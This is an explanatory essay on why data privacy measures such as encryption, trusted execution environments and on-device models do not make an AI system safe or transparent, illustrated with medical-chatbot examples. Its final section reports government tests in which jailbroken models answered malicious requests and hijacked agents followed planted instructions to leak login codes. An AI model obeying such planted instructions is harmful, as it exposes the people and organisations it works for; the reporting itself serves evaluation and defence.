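# Data privacy mistaken for safety and transparency in AI systems

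## What privacy, safety and transparency mean for an AI system

Data privacy in AI concerns who can see the information that people give to an AI system. Safety concerns whether the system causes harm, and transparency concerns what people can find out about it. Sellers of AI products often present the three together, and a buyer can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions could keep users' information private but still give harmful advice, and people might be able to find out little about how it works.

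Suppose a company offers this chatbot in three versions. One runs on the patient's phone, one on ordinary cloud servers, and one in the cloud inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a server designed to stop even the server's operator from reading the data inside. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the chatbot tells her she can. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, so she should not take ibuprofen without asking her doctor.

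### One prompt, three routes

The app passes her question to a small model in her phone's memory, and the answer appears on the screen. She can read both, and so can anyone who picks up the phone unlocked, or any malware on it. The company cannot, provided the app does what the company promises. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) points out that a provider can set up a messaging app to send readable copies of messages elsewhere without any action by the user, and that an average user would find this very hard to detect.

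In the ordinary cloud version, the phone encrypts the question before sending it. Encryption scrambles readable text (plaintext) into ciphertext, which only the holder of the right secret key can turn back. The café's wifi router and the mobile carrier therefore handle ciphertext, though they can usually still see metadata, which is information about a message rather than its content, such as which service the phone contacted and when. The company's server then decrypts the question, because the model needs plaintext to produce a useful answer. From that point, the company's software can log the question and its staff can read it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that a limited number of authorised employees and outside service providers may view content from its consumer services to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve the models if the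 user has not opted out. OpenAI may keep even a "temporary" chat, which stays out of the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The TEE version adds two steps. Before sending anything, the phone requests and checks a remote attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware that identifies the code it is running. The phone then encrypts the question so that only a key inside the TEE can open it. The company's other machines relay the ciphertext. Inside the TEE, the code decrypts the question, runs the model on the plaintext and encrypts the answer before sending it back. The code therefore reads the whole exchange, while the company's staff cannot read any of it unless the hardware is breached or the code copies the text out. Knodel and colleagues describe a history of practical attacks on TEEs, including some that no known technique can fully prevent. The patient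 also has to trust the chip maker and everyone who handled the machine on its way to the data centre.

Real products mix these routes. When Knodel and colleagues described Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's phones and computers, in March 2025, it ran a model of about three billion parameters on the device. It sent harder requests to a TEE on Apple's servers and could pass some to ChatGPT if the user had enabled this. Software on the phone chose the route, but Apple had not published the criteria, so users could not tell from the documentation which requests would stay on the phone and which would go to Apple's servers.

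If the same model sits at the end of every route, the patient reads the same bad advice about ibuprofen whichever version she bought.

### Privacy properties: who cannot see what

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group that promotes trusted execution environments (TEEs), sorts data into three states: in transit across a network, at rest in storage, and in use during processing. Encryption in transit protects data from people on the network, and encryption at rest protects it from someone who steals a disk, but neither stops a company that holds the keys from reading it. In July 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT's health feature, which can draw on users' medical records, to adults across the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company encrypts all conversations at rest and in transit. It can do so and still let staff read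 chats for the reasons it lists. TEE processing aims to protect data in use as well.

End-to-end encryption (E2EE) is a stricter arrangement in which only the communicating endpoints hold the keys, so a service such as Signal or WhatsApp cannot read the messages it carries between two people. Knodel and colleagues explain that an outsider must not be able to learn even the first letter of a message. The idea is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company that carries the message also runs the machine that receives it. Knodel and colleagues do not count the company as a third party when a user puts a question directly to its cloud assistant. A company could therefore encrypt the warfarin question from the patient to its own server and still read it.

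Knodel and colleagues argue that using a trusted execution environment (TEE) does not turn a chatbot into an end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) service. The encryption in E2EE relies on mathematical problems that have survived decades of scrutiny, while a TEE relies on the hardware being sound. The two can fail for different reasons, so one cannot simply replace the other. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on ciphertext without decrypting it, would in principle remove the need for special hardware, but the obstacle is cost. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate by the company Zama of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model.

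Data locality means that data is stored or processed in a chosen place, such as the user's own device or server. How much protection it gives depends on how strictly one defines "place". Knodel and colleagues use the strict term "endpoint-local", which requires the whole computation to happen on the user's physical device, so a private cloud container for one user does not qualify. Data residency is locality at the scale of a country or region, usually required by a contract or law. It affects which courts and governments can reach the data, but does not by itself stop the provider's staff from accessing it.

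Storing data in a region is also different from processing it there. Under OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, as of April 2026, eligible business customers could store content in any of ten countries or regions, including Japan, but could have the model run in-region only in the United States or Europe. A hospital in Osaka could store its records in Japan while a model processed them on another continent.

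Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to keep prompts and responses after it has processed a request. The company's server still reads the warfarin question to answer it. But if the company keeps its word, no employee, hacker or lawyer with a subpoena can open the question next month. The patient cannot check from her phone whether the company kept a copy.

### Questions about the system and its users

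Whether the advice about ibuprofen was any good is a question of safety, and none of these properties bears on it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows an international standard in defining a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The conditions matter because a chatbot that is harmless for people with hay fever can be dangerous for people on warfarin. To test whether a chatbot is safe, someone has to ask it many realistic questions and have doctors mark the answers.

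Hundreds of physicians helped OpenAI develop test scenarios and marking schemes for its health feature, covering accuracy, safety and whether the model refers people to a doctor when it should. Physicians also tested the feature before release, and OpenAI still warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The same announcement describes the feature's encryption, but that came out of separate work, and strengthening it would not change the physicians' marks.

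Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a given output. NIST distinguishes how the system reached a decision (explainability) from what the output means for the user (interpretability), but in ordinary usage "explainability" covers both. The chatbot may have overlooked the word "warfarin", or it may have learned from web pages for healthy people. Having the model on her own phone does not help the patient find out which, because the model is a file of several billion numbers. It may help a researcher, who can examine a local model's internals in ways that a cloud service would not permit, but someone still has to do that investigation.

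Transparency about the system covers what it is and how its makers built and tested it. People easily confuse this with openness about data handling. OpenAI's help page on consumer data explains who may read a chat, but not how often ChatGPT gets drug interactions wrong. Remote attestation is harder to classify because it does reveal something about the system. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code that is running, and experts can inspect that code if the company publishes it. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the model is good or bad.

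Oversight means that someone other than the system can examine what it does and correct or stop it. With the ordinary cloud version, the company can find the ibuprofen answer in its logs and change the model for every user the same day. With the TEE version, it can still replace the model for everyone, but it has to learn of the mistake from its own tests or from a complaint. With the phone version, it has to learn of the mistake in the same way, and then each patient has to install an update.

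Misuse monitoring means examining how people use an AI service in order to detect harmful or forbidden activity. It differs from oversight, which deals with faults in the system rather than suspected wrongdoing by the user. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise lists misuse as a source of harm separate from malfunction and unintended actions. (Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that a White House order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* gives examples of misuse monitoring, including additional checks on biological and cybersecurity requests, and warnings and account suspensions over child sexual abuse material.

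Suppose another user asks the medical chatbot how much of a common drug would kill an adult. A nurse or a crime novelist might ask that, but the question looks more suspicious if the same account has spent the week asking how poisoners escape suspicion. Spotting this takes cross-request detection, misuse monitoring that looks for patterns over many requests, sessions or accounts. It works only if some person or program can examine the requests together. The cloud company can do so if it keeps them. If the chatbot runs on the phone, nobody outside can, and if it runs in the TEE, only the code inside can. Misuse monitoring conflicts with privacy here, because whatever hides conversations from the company also hides them from its abuse investigators.

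Client-side scanning is one attempt to get around the conflict. Software checks content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, and acts on matches or reports them. For images, it often relies on a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that should stay nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the picture. Fingerprints can find known material, which is abuse images that someone has already confirmed and listed in a database. New material has no database entry to match, so software has to classify the picture by its content.

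| Property | Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Can someone on the network read the prompt? | Inspection of the connection |
| Encryption at rest | Can someone who steals the disk read it? | Inspection of the storage and of who holds the keys |
| E2EE | Can the service carrying the message read it? | The design and code of the app |
| TEE processing | Can the server's operator read it during processing? | Remote attestation, plus trust in the hardware |
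| Data locality | Does it leave the chosen place? | A record of the device's network traffic |
| Data residency | Which country or region holds it? | A contract and an audit |
| ZDR | Can anyone read it later? | A contract and an audit |
| Safety | Does the system cause harm? | Tests on realistic cases, records of incidents |
| Explainability | Why this output? | Analysis of the model |
| Transparency about the system | What is it, and how did its makers build and test it? | Published documentation |
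| Oversight | Who can notice and correct a failure? | A check of who has both access and authority |
| Misuse monitoring | Who notices a harmful user? | A check of who, or what software, examines use |

### Separate characteristics in the NIST framework

Official guidance keeps these questions apart too. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency released in January 2023 for voluntary use, contains a list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

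- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability, together with transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST is now revising the framework. According to the notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions concerns the distinction between privacy and safety.

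Separate headings are weak evidence that the properties are distinct, since a committee can split one property into seven. A counterexample is stronger evidence, and NIST outlines one in calling "inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced, and transparent systems" undesirable. The warfarin chatbot in its TEE, with its code open to inspection, would be such a system.

NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict, and mentions a possible tradeoff between interpretability and privacy. For example, a chatbot that justified its advice by showing the most similar patient records from its training data would give a helpful explanation but breach those patients' confidence. NIST adds that privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Random noise that hides any one patient barely affects statistics on a million people, but it may obscure real patterns in data on forty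 people with a rare disease. NIST offers no formula for these choices, which it says depend on the values at stake in each setting.

Transparency helps people check whether a system has the other characteristics. NIST says that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has these faults. Confidentiality does not help with such checks, and it can hinder them when the evidence of a failure is in the conversations.

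### Privacy as one part of safety

Privacy is one part of safety, because a leak of personal data is itself a harm. If the company leaks the warfarin question, an employer or insurer may learn that the patient has a heart or clotting problem, and she may suffer for it. A TEE that prevents the leak makes the chatbot safer in that respect, but it does not change the risk of bleeding.

Encryption also can't prevent some leaks that come from a model's own answers. Knodel and Fábrega (2025) explain in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* that models often memorise pieces of their training data and can reproduce them in answers to other people. If a company trained its chatbot on patients' questions, the chatbot could reveal one patient's information to another, even if the company did the training in private. OpenAI rules out training its foundation models on connected medical records and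 on the conversations that use them.

A model that can act through other apps could also share more than the user asked it to. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has ChatGPT send a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data. The company has added checks that the sharing matches the request, and it has testers try to defeat them. If the model included the user's diagnosis in that message, the running partner would learn of it even if every encrypted connection worked correctly.

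## Arguments that treat privacy as proof of safety or transparency

Because privacy is one part of safety, people often call a private product "safer", and they are usually right. In the following examples, "safe" means "private". In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, Olejnik calls running a model on one's own computer "a safer alternative" and explains that no third party can then read the prompts. Brown University's *Introducing Transcribe 2.0* describes a transcription tool as "safe for sensitive data". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says on-device AI reduces the risk of data leaks.

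Other arguments go further and use facts about who can see the data, or about the law or code that protects it, to draw conclusions about how the AI behaves or how much anyone can know about it.

### "The data never leaves the device, so the AI is safe"

In a blog post called *AI Safety Farce*, Pedersen (2026) criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for investing too little in private inference, which means running a model on the user's own device or on encrypted data. Pedersen writes that only private inference lets people use AI "without the risk for mass surveillance and manipulation". The argument runs roughly like this:

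1. With private inference, the provider cannot collect what users tell the model.
2. A provider that cannot collect this data can neither surveil users nor manipulate them.
3. Therefore, private inference removes the risk of surveillance and manipulation.

The argument is mostly sound about surveillance but not about manipulation, because a model manipulates people through its answers, as Pedersen also writes, and those answers still reach the user. A company could train a model to recommend its own brand of painkiller, and the model would keep recommending it with the phone in flight mode. Private inference would stop the company from building a file on each user to tailor the sales pitch, but a local model that can read the user's messages has much of the same information.

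Keeping data on the device does not even guarantee privacy. Chung and Badhe (2026), two Google researchers, point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local inference determines only where the computation happens. An assistant on a phone could combine a calendar entry with an email, infer that the phone's owner is ill, and mention it in a message to her colleagues. Chung and Badhe examined the public documentation of four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft. On a scale from 0 to 3, all four scored 1 both for limiting the data the AI can draw on and for keeping different areas of a person's life apart. They did not test the software, so a low score means that the company documents a control only vaguely, and the control may work better or worse in practice.

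### "Encryption makes it trustworthy"

The 2025 Confidential Computing Summit, an industry conference on trusted execution environments (TEEs), held a panel called "Beyond Explainability". According to the programme, "explainability is no longer enough", and the panel would explore "provable guarantees of privacy, integrity, and security" as a new foundation for business AI. In Mindstone's *Confidential Computing and Private LLMs*, a speaker from the company nCloud promises that businesses "can trust their AI through the use of novel privacy-enhancing technologies".

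1. Encryption and secure hardware stop outsiders from reading the data or tampering with the model.
2. A business can trust an AI system if outsiders cannot read its data or tamper with it.
3. Therefore, a business can trust an AI system that has this protection.

The word "trust" changes meaning partway through these arguments. Someone may trust a discreet friend with a secret but not trust the friend's medical advice. Similarly, a hospital could have good reason to trust a chatbot with its patients' records but no reason to trust its answers about drugs.

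Protection against tampering helps with safety, since an intruder could otherwise alter the model to give bad advice. But it also leaves the model's existing faults in place. Encryption cannot replace explainability, because it does not help a bank manager understand why the system rejected a loan application.

### "We host it ourselves, so its risks are gone"

A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers benefits from no longer depending on a vendor who might read its data, change the model without warning or withdraw it. But the model's weights are the same wherever it runs, and only tests can show how it behaves. The hospital also takes on work that a vendor might have done, such as fixing faults and watching for misuse.

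Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, says that its chatbot Lumo uses open-source language models and runs in Proton's European data centres, and that this gives users "much greater transparency into the way Lumo works" than any other major AI assistant offers.

1. Lumo runs open models in European data centres that Proton operates.
2. Running open models in such data centres lets users see how an assistant works.
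3. Therefore, Lumo is more transparent than its rivals.

Keeping data centres in Europe doesn't make Proton's assistant, Lumo, more transparent, because users can't see into a server in Frankfurt any better than one in Virginia. Open models could help, but only if users know which model answered them and what instructions Proton gave it. Dingemanse (2025) looked for this information for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, and called Lumo the least open "open" assistant the index had ever added.

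Proton replied that Lumo isn't a model, and that Lumo's privacy policy lists the open models it uses. Dingemanse found four models on the list, but Proton had published neither Lumo's standing instructions nor its method for choosing which model handles a question. Dingemanse could find open code only for the mobile and web apps. In August 2026, the index still listed Lumo's underlying model as undisclosed.

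### "It complies with privacy law, so it is reliable"

HIPAA is the American law that protects health information, and the GDPR is the European Union's general law on personal data. Cobrix's *HIPAA Compliant AI Tools for Medical Practices*, a vendor's blog post, promises in its subtitle to tell clinics "What's Safe, What's Not". It mentions staff who use AI to look up medication interactions, and calls HIPAA-compliant tools "the baseline requirement for safe AI adoption". Strictly, a baseline is only a minimum. A busy clinic could easily take it for the whole requirement:

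1. This tool complies with HIPAA.
2. A tool that complies with HIPAA is safe for clinical work.
3. Therefore, staff can rely on it to look up drug interactions.

*AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Hart, lists HIPAA's privacy, security and breach notification rules as the ones that apply to healthcare providers and insurers. These rules require providers to analyse threats to patients' information, train their staff and secure their computers, according to Mayo Clinic Platform. A chatbot can comply with all of them and still give dangerous advice, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin.

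The GDPR goes further by requiring personal data to be accurate and giving people some rights over fully automated decisions. But its accuracy requirement does not cover whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, because that is a fact about drugs, not personal data.

Some vendors treat privacy and safety separately. Paubox, which also writes for healthcare providers, warns that language models may miss drug interactions and the dose changes that kidney disease requires, and covers HIPAA under a separate heading. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) calls for safety standards specific to health AI. It criticizes developers for often judging models by multiple-choice medical exams, which measure test-taking rather than whether the advice is safe in a clinic.

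The first premise is often doubtful too. In *How Healthcare Organizations Must Vet AI Vendors That Overstate Their Compliance*, the law firm Fisher Phillips warns that labels such as "encrypted" or "HITRUST certified" do not establish HIPAA compliance. Even compliance may not protect privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors to explain why privacy seems to be in more danger than ever even though privacy laws have multiplied.

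A related mistake is to read a law about AI as if it were only about privacy. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *Privacy in an AI World Should be the Default Not a Feature* mentions the EU AI Act and says that proof of confidentiality is "precisely what regulators are trying to express in legal language". The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to allow human oversight, and a perfectly confidential system could be inaccurate and prevent oversight.

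### "The code is public, so the model is transparent"

In early 2026, the social network X published code for the system that chooses posts for users' feeds. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that people could now watch the company improve the system "in real-time and with transparency".

1. X has published the code that ranks posts.
2. Anyone who can read a system's code can see how it makes decisions.
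3. Therefore, the ranking is transparent.

The second premise used to be roughly true. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the version that X published in 2023 scored posts with a formula in which a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. In the newer version, a language model predicts which posts a user will like or share. "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model", the researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni told Engadget. X did not release the billions of numbers that determine the model's predictions, the training data, or the weight it gives to each kind of interaction.

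A similar claim appears in work on decentralised AI, which runs models across many independent computers. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) describes such a network and calls decentralisation crucial for "trustworthy, transparent, and robust AI". Decentralisation could prevent one company from controlling access to a model, but it doesn't make the model any easier to understand.

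### Why a private version gives the same answers

These arguments share a flaw, which a little algebra makes clear. Let x be the user's prompt, f the model and f(x) its answer. A phone that runs the model computes f(x). A TEE decrypts x, computes f(x) and encrypts it for the trip back. With homomorphic encryption, the phone sends the encrypted prompt Enc(x) and decrypts what the server returns:

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

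Here Eval(f, Enc(x)) is the server's computation on the encrypted prompt. The equation states that decrypting the result gives f(x), the same answer the model would give without encryption. A scheme that returned any other answer would be broken. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes the overhead of encrypted computation as extra computing and communication. If f(x) is false or dangerous, it is still false or dangerous after decryption.

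Suppose a father asks the medical chatbot how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) to give his daughter, who weighs 22 pounds, or 10 kilograms. At a standard 15 milligrams per kilogram, she should get 150 milligrams. The chatbot mistakes the 22 for kilograms, multiplies it by 15 and recommends 330 milligrams. Four such doses in a day come to 132 milligrams per kilogram. The usual daily limit is 75, and several days at the higher amount could damage her liver.

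A toy version of encryption shows why encrypting the weight doesn't correct the mistake. The father's phone picks a secret number, such as 1,000, adds it to the weight, 22, and sends 1,022. The server multiplies by 15 and returns 15,330. The phone subtracts 15 times the secret number, or 15,000, and displays 330. The weight stays hidden from the server, but the child still gets more than twice the right dose. Real schemes use far stronger encryption and handle far longer calculations, but they preserve mistakes in the same way.

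The equation compares private and ordinary versions of the same model, but a phone often holds a different, smaller model than the cloud does. This model, g, may give a better or worse answer than f, and someone has to test it to find out. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the father might get a different answer if he asked again, but encryption does not change the odds of each answer.

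Privacy can still improve a chatbot's advice indirectly, by making users more willing to share relevant information. A woman asking about acetaminophen might hide her heavy drinking from a chatbot that keeps records but mention it to one that doesn't. Heavy drinking makes acetaminophen more dangerous for the liver, so a good model would then give her better advice, though a bad one would ignore what she had told it.

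### What attestation and zero-knowledge proofs establish

Attestation has the same problem, even though it provides evidence about the computation itself. According to Fortanix's *AI Attestation*, a page from a company that sells the technology, it verifies a "genuine, unmodified and secure execution environment". Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* likewise lists attestation of the running program, alongside hardware isolation, among the guarantees of a confidential service. If the father's phone receives a valid attestation, he knows that the server is running the chatbot that the company published, with no secret changes, but that chatbot still confuses pounds with kilograms.

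Attestation may also leave privacy questions unanswered. Chung and Badhe note that it does not establish whether a system uses data in a way that suits the task. For example, a faithfully attested assistant could still read a user's medical letters to plan her holiday.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this works for a chatbot or similar service. The client sends an input x, and the company uses its secret model to compute an answer y, which it returns with a proof. The client's software checks the proof, which confirms that y is the model's output for x without revealing anything about the numbers inside the model. If the company has also published a commitment, a kind of digital seal on those numbers, the client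 knows which model produced y. The proof keeps the model secret from the client, but the company still reads x.

The proof would show the father that the model computed f(22) = 330 correctly, even though 330 is dangerous as a dose. He could verify every multiplication and still not know why the model treated 22 pounds as 22 kilograms.

Such proofs also take a lot of computation. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that a system called zkGPT cut proof time to under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The model on Apple's phones is about 25 times that size. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs. It estimated that proofs for the largest models would cost orders of magnitude more than would be commercially viable.

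Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs solve one problem that matters for safety. A company could have doctors test an expensive model, publish the good results and then quietly serve customers a cheaper one. With an attestation or proof of which model is running, customers can tell whether the test results apply to it. The evidence of safety still comes from the doctors' tests.

A proof can also cover a measurement of the model's behaviour. With *FairZK* (2025), a company can prove that its model meets a chosen mathematical standard of fairness while keeping the model secret. Other researchers have worked on proofs of accuracy. The chatbot company might one day prove that its model answered 980 of 1,000 dosing questions correctly. That would be evidence about behaviour, but its value would depend on the questions. If every question gave the weight in kilograms, the model could earn that score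 and still give the father a wrong answer.

Meta's *How We're Building Scam Alert* (2026) acknowledges that knowing which model runs is different from knowing what it does. It describes an optional WhatsApp feature that uses a model on the phone to look for scams in messages from strangers. Meta records a fingerprint of every version of the model in a public log kept by another organisation, and the phone rejects any model that is not in the log. This prevents Meta from secretly sending one user a special model. But Meta writes that these protections leave "a more fundamental question", namely how anyone can verify that the model looks only for scams.

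Meta's solution is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outside researchers can run their own messages through it. Users can also open a record of what the model flagged on their phone. This is the right kind of evidence about how the model behaves, though researchers learn most about the messages they test.

### Privacy as a safety control

Defenders of private AI can accept all this and still argue that privacy is a safety control. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and legal troubles. A provider that never holds this information cannot lose it to hackers, sell it, or hand it to a government. The opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine adds that a company can break its promises under pressure from governments or investors, but has nothing to surrender if it cannot read what is in its system.

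This argument is a good reason to build privacy into the design and to count a product that leaks data as unsafe, but it doesn't show that the product's answers are correct.

Pedersen makes a broader point about power, which is that a company would still hold intimate records on millions of people even if its AI did exactly what the company intended. Pedersen concludes that how companies deploy AI is "as important as" alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If both are important, deploying an AI system privately cannot make up for failing to align it.

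Monitoring can also do harm itself. In an interview with CyberScoop, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, objected to a British bill that would let a regulator order scanning on everyone's device, calling the result "a regime of mass surveillance". People who know that someone may read their messages may avoid asking about abortion or looking for help with an addiction. This is a reason to weigh the harms of monitoring and to prefer safeguards that do not use anyone's conversations, such as testing a model before release, but it does not show that people misuse an unmonitored AI any less.

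Whittaker supported another part of the same bill, which would give researchers access to tech companies' data. The two positions are consistent, since she wants to protect people's privacy and have companies scrutinized.

Defenders of local AI also point to the control it gives users. Google (2024) launched Scam Detection, an on-device feature that listens for signs of fraud during phone calls. It is off by default, and users can stop it in the middle of a call. Someone who runs an open model on her own computer has more control, because she can examine or delete the model, or refuse an update. This is real oversight, but it depends on her noticing that something is wrong. The father has no reason to switch off the chatbot, even though he could do so at any moment.

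The settings also give control only to the device's owner. In TechRadar's *The great privacy revolt*, Parsons of the Mozilla Foundation asks "who's counting as the user?" and points out that the person on the other end of a call can't access the settings.

### Whether an on-device function should exist at all

When Google demonstrated its call scanning in May 2024, it stressed that the scanning happened entirely on the phone. Whittaker still called the feature "incredibly dangerous". She argued that software that listens for scams could, with a small change, listen for people seeking abortions or employees planning to expose their company. *Google's call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* reported that other experts shared her concern and feared that scanning built into phones could lead to centralised censorship.

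Whittaker approves of some on-device AI. In *Signal's Meredith Whittaker*, she describes a small model in the Signal app that finds faces in crowd photos so that users can blur them, and calls it a great use of AI. Her objections depend on what the software is for and who profits from it.

The security blog post *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (nadim.computer, 2024) defends Google on the grounds that spam filters and photo albums have scanned people's files locally for years, and that the main danger to privacy arises when software reports what it finds. Apple designed its abandoned 2021 system for detecting child abuse images to send reports, while Google's feature sends none. The post dismisses other concerns as speculation about what Google might do later.

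The post is right about the feature as Google described it, and Google's *Use Scam Detection*, a help page that already covers 2026 phones, still lists the feature as off by default. But Whittaker's objection depends only partly on a prediction. A program that warns people about scams and one that cuts off calls about abortion could both run entirely on the phone without reporting to anyone, so people can't judge which to accept by whether it is "on-device."

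### Privacy as a pretext for secrecy

Companies can also cite privacy to keep outsiders from examining them. Van Loo (2022) collects examples in *Privacy Pretexts*. Amazon, Meta and Google withhold information from competitors in the name of privacy, and banks under investigation tell the American consumer finance regulator that they must protect their customers' files. Van Loo grants that such claims usually contain some truth, which makes them effective.

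A dispute between Facebook and researchers at New York University (NYU) shows how hard it can be to tell a real privacy reason from a pretext. The researchers ran the Ad Observatory, which used a browser extension to study advertising on Facebook. On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts. It said it had done so to comply with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to NYU's *FTC rejects Facebook's justification for cutting off researchers as 'inaccurate'*.

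Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook's Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021) reports that Facebook complained the Ad Observatory extension collected usernames and links to profiles, some of which were not public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had reviewed the extension and recommended it because it respected users' privacy.

Facebook soon changed its explanation. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the company now said that the researchers had broken its privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order. On 5 August, Levine (2021), the acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the original explanation was inaccurate, as the company had by then acknowledged. The order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine hoped that the company was not using privacy "as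 a pretext to advance other aims".

The letter shows that the legal justification was wrong, but not what Facebook's motive was. Facebook had reason to be careful with outsiders who collect data, since it had agreed to pay $5 billion in a settlement over the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

Whether privacy justifies such a refusal depends partly on what the inspector needs to see. A tester can check whether the medical chatbot confuses pounds with kilograms by asking it about a hundred invented children. This exposes no patient, so patients' privacy is no reason to forbid it. Finding out how many real children received the wrong dose is harder, because someone may have to read real conversations. In *The Missing Regulatory State* (2019), Van Loo calls the tension between regulation and privacy "largely illusory", because monitoring a business is different from spying on a person. That distinction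 works well for a bank's lending rules but less well for chatbot logs, where the company's mistakes and the patient's private details are in the same sentences.

Privacy technology can also unintentionally blur responsibility. *You Still See Me* (2024) examines homomorphic encryption and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Since no company gathers the data in the usual sense, nobody might be legally responsible for collecting it, or the users themselves might even be. The company that trains the model could then escape accountability for what it does with the results.

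### The belief that a monitored system is safe

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a system is safe because someone is watching it. Google warns on its help page that Scam Detection cannot catch every scam and that scammers constantly change their tactics. A call may therefore be a scam even if the phone gives no alert.

The company behind the medical chatbot could store every conversation and still miss the problem in the father's. Misuse monitoring is designed to catch people trying to do harm, and he is only asking about a fever. An employee who happened to open the chat would see an ordinary question and a confident answer, and to catch the problem would have to notice that the weight was in pounds.

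## Tests of AI systems that keep data local or protected

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Testers can therefore question it on their own servers and find out how it behaves when its developer can't see the conversation.

### Malicious requests, hijacking and political slant

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's online service.

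CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an incoming message. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. Ticong reports that in one test, agents using the older R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models.

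These were simulations, but they show how a local model can still cause a privacy breach. A hospital's own agent could email patient records to an attacker without contacting the company that made the model.

CAISI measured political slant by counting how often answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated them four times as often as the American models. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

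CAISI found a larger gap between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. A company that tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of the slant.

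### What self-hosting changes

People who use DeepSeek's online service send their prompts to DeepSeek. Self-hosting prevents this but doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps its built-in refusals and political slant. Ticong makes this point about the political answers. Since CAISI ran the weights itself, the slant appears to come from the model rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

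CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek doesn't directly measure the effect of moving the model, because CAISI did not put the same questions to DeepSeek's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to measuring this effect. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. CAISI downloaded it, ran it on cloud servers it controlled, and repeated two of Z.ai's tests, one in science and one in mathematics, to check for setup errors. It got the same results as Z.ai, so moving the model had not noticeably changed its ability.

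CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might still give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A provider can, for example, screen requests before they reach the model, but a hospital that downloads the weights doesn't get that screening. A self-hosted model may therefore be less safe than the same model on its developer's servers.

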